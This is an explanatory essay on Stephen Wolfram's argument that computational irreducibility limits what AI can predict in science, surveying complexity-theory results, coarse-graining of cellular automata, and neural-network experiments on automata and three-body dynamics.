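# Stephen Wolfram's essay "Can AI Solve Science?" and its argument that computation limits what AI can predict

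## What the essay argues

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who founded and runs Wolfram Research, which makes the Mathematica software. He received a doctorate from Caltech at 20, according to Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*. He later left academia to build research software and write *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a 1,200-page book arguing that nature follows very simple computational rules.

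Stephen Wolfram published a long essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, on his website on 5 March 2024. He starts from the belief that AI will eventually "do everything" and asks whether it could then answer all of science's open questions. His answer is "inevitably and firmly no". When *Reason* asked him two months later what it would mean to solve science, he began by saying that people have come to expect science to predict what will happen.

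In the essay, "AI" means systems that learn from examples, usually neural networks (functions whose many adjustable numbers are set by training). Wolfram often adds that the examples include a great deal of human scientific writing or data about the world. Ordinary programs don't count as AI, however clever their results. In 1981 Wolfram had a computer run every rule of a certain simple kind and found behaviour he had never imagined. In 2000 a similar search found a shorter axiom for logic than any previously known. He credits both discoveries to computers but not to AI. A network that writes and runs programs is harder to classify, since running them is ordinary computation. Wolfram's doubts are about what the network can do without running programs.

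Wolfram sorts scientific work into three kinds. The first is predicting what a system will do next or what a theory implies. The second is explaining, by giving people an account they can follow or an analogy between two systems. The third is finding new things, such as a chemical with a given property or simply something interesting. All three face the same central obstacle, which he most likes to illustrate with cellular automata.

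### Two rules, one with a shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that changes in steps, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from the values in its neighbourhood. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and are black or white, and each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the next colour for each, so there are 256 possible rules. Each rule's number comes from reading its eight results as binary digits.

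Under rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right is black. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, alternate cells in each row are always white. The other cells in row *t*, numbered from 0 to *t* starting at the left edge, match row *t* of Pascal's triangle, with black for odd entries and white for even ones. They match because each entry in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd when exactly one of those two is odd. By a theorem that Édouard Lucas proved in the 1870s, the cell numbered *k* is black exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary position where *k* has a 1.

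For example, the colors in row 1000 can be found by writing 1000 as a sum of powers of two, which is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Position 8 is black because the sum includes 8, and position 16 is white because the sum does not include 16. This method doesn't require drawing the rows above, and the work grows only with the number of binary digits in the row number *t*, which is ten here. Wolfram calls a process like this computationally reducible, meaning that a shortcut gives the outcome without running every step.

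Rule 30 looks no harder than rule 90, but no one knows a similar shortcut for it. A new cell copies the cell above-left if the other two cells above it are both white, and takes the opposite colour otherwise. From one black cell, the centre column begins black, black, white, black, and then looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported 500,025,038 black cells in the column's first billion, and no statistical test he had tried found a significant departure from randomness. Running the rule directly to reach the column's *n*th cell takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or about a million for row 1000.

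Wolfram offered $30,000 in 2019 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least on the order of *n* steps. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent project working on the first question. Erica Jen made progress on that question in 1986 by showing that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. No one has ruled out longer repeating patterns, even simple alternation.

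The third question is the most relevant to the essay. A process is computationally irreducible if its outcome cannot be found with much less work than running its steps. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, but he has no proof. The definition allows for smaller savings, and he expects that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work of computing the centre column to somewhat below *n*². He also calls the threshold of *n* in the prize question somewhat arbitrary.

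One visible reason the rule 90 trick does not carry over to rule 30 is that rule 30 involves multiplication. If black is 1 and white is 0, rule 90 only adds cells, keeping the remainder after division by two. Rule 30 adds three cells and the product of two of them. Without that product it would be rule 150, for which Wolfram gives a shortcut that also only inspects binary digits. Condrey shows the difference with a row that has one black cell on each side of a white centre. The centre stays white forever under rule 90, because the two sides cancel at every step, but not under rule 30.

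A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one digit at a time. Such a machine can apply the rule 90 test with two states if it reads *k* and *t* side by side. For rule 30's centre column, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a machine reading the binary digits of *n*, lowest digit first, would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out a very simple digit formula of that type, but a larger machine or another kind of shortcut may still exist, and the prize questions remain open.

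### Pockets, and a principle

An irreducible system can still have aspects that can be predicted with little computation, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Rule 30 has good examples along its edges. On every even row, a white triangle begins one cell inside the right edge, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler explains that its width depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. Since 2 divides both 8 and 1000 three times, the triangles at those rows have the same width. This predicts part of row 1000 without any simulation. It doesn't help predict the centre column, which lies deeper inside the pattern with each row, where the repeating periods become enormous.

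Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, and he says this is why science is possible. Scientists have found some of these pockets and written them down, mostly as mathematical formulas.

Wolfram's argument also relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the thesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Some of the support comes from tiny systems that are universal, which means they can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Examples include rule 110, a close relative of rule 30, and a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with two states and three colours. The proof that this machine is universal won an earlier Wolfram prize in 2007. These examples support the principle but don't prove it. Wolfram believes that rule 30 is universal too, but nobody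 has shown this.

### The argument in six steps

Wolfram does not number his premises. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. Natural processes are computations. A system works out its own behaviour by applying its rules step by step.
2. People and AI systems also have to compute in order to predict, and by the Principle of Computational Equivalence their computations are no more sophisticated than the ones they are trying to predict.
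3. So there is no general way to jump ahead of a system and get its outcome early.
4. Science cannot avoid questions whose answers are irreducible.
5. So no method can solve all of science.
6. Trained networks do "shallow computation". They exploit regularities, and so they succeed only in pockets of reducibility.

Wolfram relies on his Physics Project, an attempt to derive physics from simple rewriting rules, for the first step. But the argument would also work under the weaker assumption that many of the systems scientists study behave like rule 30 in the relevant respect.

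The move from step 2 to step 3 needs more care, because sophistication, in the sense of universality, concerns which computations a system can perform, not how fast it can perform them. Two machines can perform exactly the same computations while one reaches a particular answer far sooner. Wolfram made a version of this point in 2019, when he wrote that universality does not determine how long a particular result will take to compute. The claim about speed therefore needs further support. For rule 30, that support is so far that everyone who has looked for a shortcut has failed to find one.

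Step 4 is a claim about what people want to know. Wolfram considers the obvious objection that science might keep to questions that take little computation to answer, as much of it has until now. He replies that we often have to study what we find in nature. That seems right for some questions, but he doesn't estimate how many, and his argument depends heavily on that number. If most of what people want to know about a system lies in pockets of reducibility, irreducibility elsewhere in the system matters little to them. He allows for this in his remarks on proteins and weather, where he expects success to depend on which features people care about.

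Wolfram extends the steps of his argument about prediction to the other two kinds of scientific work, explaining and finding new things. An explanation needs a reduced description that people can also understand, and he sees no guarantee of one. A pocket of reducibility may correspond to no concept that people have yet formed, just as a computer can check a long machine-made proof line by line even when its intermediate results are unfamiliar to every mathematician. Finding new things is also limited, because reaching a chosen goal may take an irreducible number of steps. Wolfram assigns the choice of goal to people, and he still gives human imagination that role in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (Wolfram, 2026).

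### A limit on every method and a limit on trained networks

Steps 1 to 5 and step 6 lead to different conclusions, and the title's question runs them together.

The first conclusion applies to anything that computes. Wolfram repeats that the limit holds "with AI or otherwise", and human science has always been subject to it, so it gives no reason to rank AI above or below people. An AI could do everything human scientists do, and do it better, or settle a long list of famous open problems, without contradicting the conclusion. The argument rules out a method that answers every question without carrying out the computation step by step. A machine can still carry out those steps. A computer running rule 30 predicts the centre column perfectly, but it has to compute every step to do so.

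The second conclusion is about trained networks. Wolfram argues that they pick up regularities, especially ones that suit human minds, and give answers that are often "roughly right" but wrong in detail. He finds this useful where an approximate answer is enough, such as when picking out promising candidates or suggesting a question to explore. For fundamental discovery, he thinks this approach "pales in comparison" with explicit computation, and he recommends combining the two. Wolfram makes clear in the essay that his company sells a language for that kind of computation.

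Step 6 does not follow from the first five. Even if irreducible processes are everywhere, that does not settle how much computation a trained network can do, or whether it can find the pockets of reducibility that exist. Wolfram's evidence comes largely from his own small tests, such as asking a network to continue the pattern of a cellular automaton. A network that performed long, exact computations would count against step 6 but not against step 5. In a talk reported in Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future*, he guessed that language models would be "somewhat successful" at finding features that allow prediction, but that irreducibility, "a monster at the gate", would put some things out of reach.

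Wolfram's closing notes are much more tentative than the "firmly no" at the start. He calls the work "just a beginning" and says that essentially every experiment could be done in more detail and with more analysis. He apologises for not having surveyed the research on AI in science, much of which had reached him only "through the grapevine". He also says he would not be surprised if better engineering dramatically improved the results that had gone badly, and that this could conceivably change the big-picture conclusions he had drawn from them. This last concession applies to step 6 but not to the general limit, which never depended on how well his networks performed.

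## What theory says about the limit

Wolfram argues from a claim about sophistication to a claim about speed. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about how sophistication and speed are related.

### Equal power, unequal speed

Two machines can be equally sophisticated, in the sense that they can carry out the same computations, and still differ in speed. The physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye give a simple example in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). They compare two Turing machines that check whether a word reads the same backwards. The number of steps grows with the square of the word's length on a machine with one tape, but in proportion to the length on a machine with two.

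With a lookup table, a computer can also predict a cellular automaton's later states faster than it could by running every step. Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that in a two-colour rule where each cell responds only to its nearest neighbours, a cell's colour after *t* steps depends on 2*t* + 1 starting cells. For ten steps, that is 21 cells, with 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible colourings. A computer can run the rule on each colouring once and store the results. It can then advance any row by ten steps with one lookup per cell, under rule 30 as well as rule 90. But to jump 100 steps, the table would need 2²⁰¹ entries, or about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

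Shortcuts that skip a fixed number of steps always exist, but the resources they need grow very rapidly as that number increases. Complexity theorists therefore usually ignore constant factors and study how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

The time hierarchy theorem does support Wolfram's general limit. It shows that some problems need more time than others, whatever program is used. For example, a machine can solve some problems in roughly *n*² log² *n* steps that no machine can solve in *n*². Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*, so no predictor can far outrun every computation. This proof doesn't need the Principle of Computational Equivalence, but it also gives no way to tell whether rule 30, or any other particular system, is one of the computations that can't be sped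 up much.

### Attempts to define irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye make irreducibility precise by considering programs that take a number *n* and produce row *n* of an automaton. Each program must work for every *n*, because the fastest program for a single known row just prints it. For rule 90, a program can write out row *n* directly in about *n* operations, while a full run needs about *n*². Nobody knows whether any program can produce row *n* that quickly for rule 30 or rule 110.

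The two authors first tried to define irreducibility by the complexity of the rows. One candidate measure was logical depth, roughly the time the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. But a process may give only a yes or a no at each step, like the centre column of rule 30, and a single digit is never deep, even if finding it takes a lot of work. They concluded that irreducibility is a property of the whole sequence of states, not of any one state.

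Their final definition calls a process irreducible if any program that can compute its *n*th state for every *n* must first compute something close to each earlier state, in order. "Close" means that a second program can recover the true state from the first program's intermediate results in much less time than an average step takes. They then prove that no program can find the *n*th state of such a process faster than an efficient simulation by more than a constant factor.

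Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definition of irreducibility after a colleague found a counterexample. He also distinguished "strongly irreducible" processes, which allow no shortcut for any *n*, from processes that allow no shortcut for infinitely many *n*. The weaker version covers a process that alternates hard answers with trivial ones.

Neither paper proves that any particular process is irreducible. The 2011 list of candidates included rules 30 and 110 and the powers of two written in decimal. The powers of two look doubtful, because a process that people normally define one step at a time can still have a shortcut. Here the shortcut is repeated squaring, which skips most of the powers in between. Zwirn himself noted two years later that powers of three have the same shortcut, since 3²ⁿ is 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ.

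### Rule 110 and parallel work

The nearest established result concerns how much parallel processing can speed up the prediction of rule 110. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Some problems in P can be solved much faster when many processors share the work. For example, processors that add pairs of numbers simultaneously can sum a million numbers in 20 rounds, while a single processor needs about a million steps. Wolfram notes that there are also fast parallel methods for multiplication and for predicting additive automata such as rule 90.

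A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most researchers believe no such solution exists, but nobody has proved it.

Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is P-complete. Rule 110 was already known to be universal, but the earlier constructions took exponentially longer than the computations they simulated, so a fast way to predict rule 110 might not have sped up anything else. Neary and Woods found a construction whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the original computation's.

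Their result and the time hierarchy theorem also imply, without any unproved assumption, that rule 110 has no general shortcut as good as rule 90's, where the work grows only with the number of digits in the row number. Rule 110 could still have a more modest shortcut.

P-completeness also falls short of irreducibility because it allows savings in total work and concerns arbitrary starting rows. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, observe that the usual complexity classes do not apply to a system with one fixed starting state, which is how Wolfram poses his prize questions. Rule 30 is only conjectured to have no fast parallel method. Wolfram wrote in 2002 that he strongly suspected this, but that there was "no way yet known" to establish it.

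### Networks with a fixed number of layers

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to neural networks and cite Wolfram's irreducibility as a related idea. They call a problem inherently serial if it has no fast parallel solution. They hypothesize that for many important tasks, including reasoning and modelling changing systems, progress requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

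Their argument compares networks with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which switch on when most of their inputs are on. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a constant number of layers, whatever the input's length, and a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of that length. A unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. If the numbers have limited precision, a few layers of gates can compute the same result, so a network with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. This applies to a single run of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When the input is longer, a transformer does more computation in parallel but uses the same number of layers.

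Rule 110 is one of the paper's examples of an inherently serial problem. The task is to find the colour of a cell *N* steps after a starting row of length *N*. If some problems in P lack fast parallel solutions, as most researchers believe, then no fixed-depth network of reasonable size can do this for all starting rows and all *N*. More training wouldn't help, since the bound holds for any setting of the network's weights. The paper describes such networks as "provably incapable" of solving general serial problems, but the proof depends on that unproved belief.

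Size matters here for the same reason as in the lookup table. A network with only three layers can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. For serial problems, though, the width may have to grow exponentially, and so may the data needed to train the network. The result also doesn't establish the length at which a particular network will start to fail, and a deep network might handle quite long runs before that point.

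Step-by-step inference avoids the bound. Each time a language model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it does a fixed amount of additional sequential work, and it can make more passes on longer problems. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each step, and networks that repeat their layers also avoid the bound.

Repetition doesn't always take a model beyond TC⁰, however. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start from noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model stays within TC⁰ if the network it uses in each round does, even with infinitely many rounds.

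This is good support for the essay's claim about "shallow computation" when a network must answer in one pass, but not when a model can reason in steps or run code. Wolfram concedes that an AI that can run the automaton's rule will predict everything, "though with great computational effort".

### Asking for less detail

Physicists can object that they rarely want to know the exact state of everything. They use coarse-graining, which describes a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and discards the fine detail. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested coarse-graining on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

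They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and worked out how each block changes over *N* steps. Then they merged the possible block patterns into a smaller set of symbols, which discards information. The merging succeeds only if the symbols follow a rule of their own, meaning that whenever two sets of three neighbouring blocks look the same after merging, the blocks they produce do too. If this holds, running the original automaton and then merging the result gives exactly the same answer as merging the starting state and then running the simpler rule.

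Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the clearest examples is rule 146, whose detailed pattern looks random. They took blocks of three cells and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which black regions shrink from both ends until they vanish. The details of rule 146 may be irreducible, but the decay of its larger black patches is easy to predict.

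The figure of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, since a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original. The complexity can fall only when the merging discards details that affect the original system's later behaviour.

Rule 110 is a more extreme case. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided it into blocks of five cells and marked the blocks with the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so the marked blocks can appear only in the starting row and vanish after one coarse step. The simplified system is therefore rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. The prediction is exact, but it is only that one pattern never comes back, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. With blocks of six, they could merge 64 patterns into 63 symbols, and larger blocks gave larger reductions.

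They present rule 110 as a proven case of an irreducible system with a predictable large-scale description. They argue that the rule is universal and "therefore" irreducible, which, like the essay, draws a conclusion about speed from a fact about computational power. Nine years later, Zwirn still listed rule 110's irreducibility as unproved.

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify 16 rules, including rule 30. They did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or a deeper obstacle.

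Sornette (2025) takes the objection further in *Mastering Uncertainty*, calling the message of computational irreducibility "misleading" because unpredictability depends on the level of description. The air molecules in a room move chaotically, but the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation. Sornette concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects our failure to find the relevant variables. The gas law shows how much a good choice of variables can achieve, but such variables may not exist for every system, and the law doesn't predict where a particular molecule will be.

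On Wolfram's account, these successes are pockets of reducibility, which he expects every irreducible system to have. He adds that a network that finds one will typically still be unable to predict everything, because much of the system's behavior outside the pocket is irreducible. Zenil and colleagues also argue that nobody can be sure a coarse prediction will keep working for every starting state and any number of steps. That concern is fair for patterns that people have only observed, but it does not apply to the 240 rules, because Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition guarantees agreement for every starting row and at every later coarse step.

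Their condition can't guarantee that the coarse description answers the question someone is asking. Wolfram and his critics largely agree on what coarse-graining can do, but they disagree about how often it gives people what they want, which none of these theorems can settle.

### Hardest cases and typical ones

The theorems above mostly concern the worst case. A problem can be P-complete even if most inputs are easy in practice. Rule 110, for instance, is trivial to predict from an all-white row, because the row stays white. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about physics with a design for a computer built from colliding billiard balls. Predicting such balls in general is as serial as running an arbitrary program, but the balls on an ordinary table are not arranged as a computer. They acknowledge that a parallel method may work for most practical cases, or give an approximate answer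 that is good enough.

Zenil and colleagues tried to measure how often shortcuts exist among very small programs. They ran every Turing machine of a certain type with three states and two symbols on 21 inputs, stopping each run after 1,000 steps. They then used software that looks for formulas behind number sequences to try to fill in the results of unfinished runs. Of 1,684 cases, the software ultimately failed on only eight (0.47%), one of which needed 894 million steps to finish. As they recognise, most tiny machines do very simple things, so the result is little guide to proteins or weather. But it shows that a class of programs can contain a few very hard cases while shortcuts can predict the results of most of the others.

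The same issue arises in mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that finding proofs will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Even where an algorithm exists, it may be too slow to be practical. Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, has such an algorithm, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that any algorithm for it needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number and *n* is large enough.

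Dean and Naibo recognise that mathematicians don't work on arbitrary statements, and that special cases can be much easier than the general problem. For example, there is a quick way to test whether numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 are prime, but it does not work for other numbers. The questions that mathematicians choose might also be easier than average, or they might be harder. In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no famous open question that computers had settled, and they wrote that such a case would be "highly germane". In a later summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they added that "nothing in principle rules out" an automated solution to such a question. The theorems they cite cover all statements at once, so they cannot show whether a particular famous question is out of reach.

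## Experiments with neural networks on simple systems

Wolfram ran a series of small tests to see how well particular neural networks do on particular systems, which theorems about whole classes of problems can't show. He presents the results mostly as pictures and compares them with the correct answers by eye. He gives few scores and rarely shows how a simpler method would have done on the same task.

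### Curves, images and paths

The simplest test uses part of a sine curve, the kind of curve that describes the motion of a weight on a spring. A small network reproduces the part of the curve in its training data but fails to continue it. More training hardly helps, and larger networks do better but still don't solve the problem. The shape of the wrong continuation reflects the network's activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its weighted inputs. Wolfram concludes that every network builds in some assumptions about its data. He accepts that a network trained on many trigonometric functions would surely continue the curve correctly.

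A formula gives the value of a sine curve at any time, so a network's failure to predict the curve can't be due to computational irreducibility. Failures in the other tests therefore don't by themselves prove irreducibility.

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If a few numbers in that layer are enough to rebuild an image, they are a compressed description of it. Wolfram trained one with only two numbers in the middle layer. It gave roughly the right results for handwritten digits, but for images of one cellular automaton they were "at best very approximate", even after training on 10 million examples. He attributes this to irreducibility.

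The network's failure has a simpler explanation. In the code Wolfram published with the essay, *Neural Net Training for "Can AI Solve Science?"*, each image starts from a random row of 64 cells. If the rule just copied each row to the next, the image would be vertical stripes and trivial to predict, but the network would probably still fail, because the two numbers would have to encode 64 random binary digits.

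Networks did better at sorting. When a network arranged images of many automata by similarity, it almost recovered the four classes of behaviour that Wolfram identified in 1983, which range from uniform patterns to random-looking ones.

He also tested transformers on a multiway system, in which several moves can apply at each step, so the possible histories form a branching graph. The system changes strings of letters by replacing A with BBB or BB with A. The task is to get from A to BABA, which he compares to finding a proof from axioms.

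One transformer was trained on valid paths and then generated new ones, one symbol at a time. Its output was perfect at first, but it later made errors and often generated strings that the rules did not allow. A second network only estimated the distance between two strings, while a program listed the legal moves and chose the one with the best estimate. This method reached the string BABA.

Wolfram writes that the second method took slightly more steps than the shortest path. That can't be right for these rules, because, as he notes soon afterwards, all paths between the same two strings have equal length. If each A counts as 5 and each B as 2, replacing A with BBB raises a string's total by 1 (from 5 to 6 for the replaced part), and so does replacing BB with A (from 4 to 5). A totals 5 and BABA totals 14, so every path from A to BABA takes nine steps. When a path exists, its length is therefore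 the difference between the two totals, and the only hard part is telling which strings can still reach the goal.

In another test, Wolfram looked for an automaton whose pattern grows from one cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. His program starts with a random three-colour rule, makes several copies with one random change each, and keeps whichever lasts closest to 50 steps. Only one of the runs he shows succeeded within 100 generations. With four colours, a rule has 64 entries to change instead of 27, and more runs succeeded.

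Wolfram points out that this search isn't AI in the essay's sense. It still shows that a search can succeed despite irreducibility. The program doesn't have to predict how long a pattern will live, because it runs each candidate and checks. He expects a network would struggle to pick better changes than random ones, but he didn't test this.

### Orbits of three bodies

For the three-body problem, Wolfram had a network predict the complete paths of three masses under gravity from their starting positions and velocities, in one pass. It did fairly well on simple paths and worse on more complicated ones, which he counts as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. But one small network's failure proves little, as the sine curve shows, and he doesn't describe trying a larger network or a different design.

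*Newton vs the machine* (Breen, Foley and colleagues, 2019) had already reported success on a narrower version of the problem. Its network gave accurate solutions over a limited time interval, up to 100 million times faster than a conventional solver. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticised the result in the Nautilus article *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019). The three bodies always had equal masses and started at rest, so only two numbers could vary, compared with ten in the general problem. With 10,000 simulated examples, the network could interpolate between known cases. Marcus and Davis also cited a mathematician's view that modern solvers are much faster than the comparison suggested.

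Three-body systems are often chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting methods, shows that with just 1% noise, runs of a standard chaotic system that start at the same point soon separate. It advises great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system beyond one Lyapunov time.

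Chaos prevents accurate forecasts when the present state isn't known precisely enough, even with unlimited computing power, while irreducibility would remain a problem even if the state were known perfectly. Wolfram's test doesn't separate the two, although he says that sensitivity to starting conditions is not the main issue in it. His network received exact starting values, but chaos still makes the task harder to learn because similar training examples can have very different outcomes.

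Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*. They simulated 160,000 systems in which two bodies orbit each other closely and a third orbits farther out, all near the boundary between stable and unstable. When predicting from the starting conditions alone whether a system would stay together, the best model scored 0.909 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a slightly different version of the task, a model given the first 512 recorded states scored 0.985, but this required simulating about a quarter of the full period first.

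Predicting the detailed orbits was much harder, and every model's errors grew as the forecast got longer. This fits the idea that stability is a pocket of reducibility, although chaos alone could explain why the detailed forecasts failed.

Some of the orbit forecasters had no training on three-body systems. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained one of them, Panda, on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, which they made by altering and combining the equations of 129 known systems. Panda forecast 9,300 new systems more accurately than rival pretrained models. In Wan and colleagues' three-body comparison, its squared error was 0.222, close to the 0.212 of a model trained specifically for the task.

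Panda had the kind of broad training that Wolfram considers after the sine test, and it shows that such training can carry over to unfamiliar systems but doesn't remove the limit on long forecasts. Lai and colleagues call growing errors "inevitable" with finite precision, and Panda's predictions eventually drift towards the average. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found Panda accurate on a food chain model for several cycles but not in the long run.

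A model can also forecast a system's long-term behaviour instead of its exact path. The model in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) reproduces the statistics of chaotic systems that were not in its training data. But in *Context parroting* (2025), a very simple method that just copies earlier patterns from its input beat several large pretrained forecasters on chaotic systems. Without a baseline like this, it is hard to know how much a network has learned.

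### The automaton test

Cellular automata avoid the problem of imprecise measurement because every cell has an exact colour. In Wolfram's main test, a network receives 64 steps of an automaton 64 cells wide and has to predict the next 64 steps. The network has 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and was trained on 32 million examples.

For each future cell, the network gives a probability of each colour. Its predictions are basically right in simple regions but often only "vaguely right" in complicated ones. Training improved the results, but Wolfram thought they probably wouldn't get much better. He couldn't rule out further jumps in performance, though, because the error sometimes dropped suddenly during training.

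Wolfram's training code shows how difficult this design made the task. The two ends of each row join to form a ring, so the rule and the 64 binary digits in the last visible row determine everything that follows. But the network has no direct way to pass that row along. It shrinks the whole picture in three stages, reduces the result to 32 numbers, and produces all 64 future rows from those numbers. In principle, 32 numbers can hold 64 binary digits, but training would have to find an exact way to pack them, and the later layers would have to unpack them without mistakes.

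The figure of 59 layers also overstates the network's depth, because it includes parallel branches and operations with nothing to train, such as resizing. Only about nine trained operations run in sequence between input and output, five of them after the 32 numbers. A network that reached the last row by applying the rule repeatedly would have to fit 64 steps into those few operations.

The published code's default settings differ from the essay's description. The code trains for 100,000 rounds of 32 examples each, or 3.2 million examples, a tenth of the number in the essay. The default network has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 800,000 in the essay, so the network behind the essay's pictures must have differed from the default.

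The failures on complicated patterns could come from the narrow middle layer, too few sequential operations, poor training or irreducibility, and the test doesn't separate these causes. Testing the same network on rule 90, which has a fast shortcut, would have helped, because a failure there would make its other failures weak evidence of irreducibility. Having a similar network predict just one step would have shown whether it could learn the rule at all.

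### Learning a rule and running it

Burtsev (2024) separated some of these causes in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*. He trained a four-layer transformer to predict a later row from ten successive rows of 20 cells. Each new cell depended on five cells in the row above, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. He tested the model on rules that were not used in training.

The transformer predicted 96% of cells correctly in the next row, 80% in the row after that, and less than 75% in later rows. Guessing would get about half right. When Burtsev gave it the rule as well, its predictions for the first two rows were nearly perfect, but accuracy still fell to about 75% for the third and fourth. The network had trouble applying the rule several times in a row, even when it didn't have to work the rule out.

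Burtsev's models needed about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers to predict one, two, three and four steps ahead, which fits the theory that a fixed-depth network can do only a limited amount of sequential work. The models did better when they predicted one row at a time and used each prediction as the next input. If a network needed two or three layers for every step, predicting 64 steps ahead would take well over a hundred layers. This is only a rough comparison with Wolfram's test because the networks and tasks were different.

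*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used the same kind of automata but counted a prediction as correct only if the entire row was right. A four-layer transformer did this 95% of the time for the next row, 40% for the one after, and less than 25% beyond that. Adding layers helped much more than making them wider, but even 16 layers weren't enough to predict four steps ahead, whereas Burtsev had needed only ten. Burtsev's measure was less strict, and his networks in that test also learned to predict the rows in between.

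The 2025 paper then gave a four-layer network more computation for each prediction. Repeating the network's layers let it predict about one step further. With reinforcement learning, the network could write intermediate symbols before its answer, and it predicted three steps ahead although the reward depended only on the final row. Training on written-out steps worked best, with over 90% accuracy up to four steps, the longest distance in the study.

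*Beyond Memorization* also turned the task into a game for large language models, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted correctly about 72% of the time one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead. The small drop suggests that it struggled mainly to find the rule, and could then work through the rounds one by one. No model got above 10% in a harder game with 20 friends. These models were from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

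In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on many cellular automata and tested them on rules they had not seen, including rule 110. Given a short history, the models continued the patterns with at least 99.99% of cells correct. The first layer collects the relevant neighbouring cells, and the second finds earlier places with the same arrangement and copies what came next. This method requires every arrangement to appear in the history, which the tests guaranteed.

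Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, removed that kind of help. Under rule 150, a new cell is black when an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Gray hid the result for one of the eight possible arrangements of those three cells throughout training. Guessing from the most similar arrangements gives the wrong answer, because changing any one cell flips the result. A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing result if it trained on several steps at once, since a wrong guess caused visible errors later. Only 8 of 80 shorter training runs succeeded, but longer training on the arrangements that had failed at first succeeded in 47 of 60 cases.

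The network learned part of a rule that was never shown directly in training, which is a small counterexample to Wolfram's description of network prediction as "fairly direct 'pattern matching'".

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, studied networks that get most of a pattern right but miss details, much as Wolfram's did. Each network was given eight frames of an automaton on an 8 by 8 grid and had to predict the next eight, under a rule not used in training. A standard convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly. It got all 512 cells right in only 18.9% of cases, because a single error can spoil everything after it.

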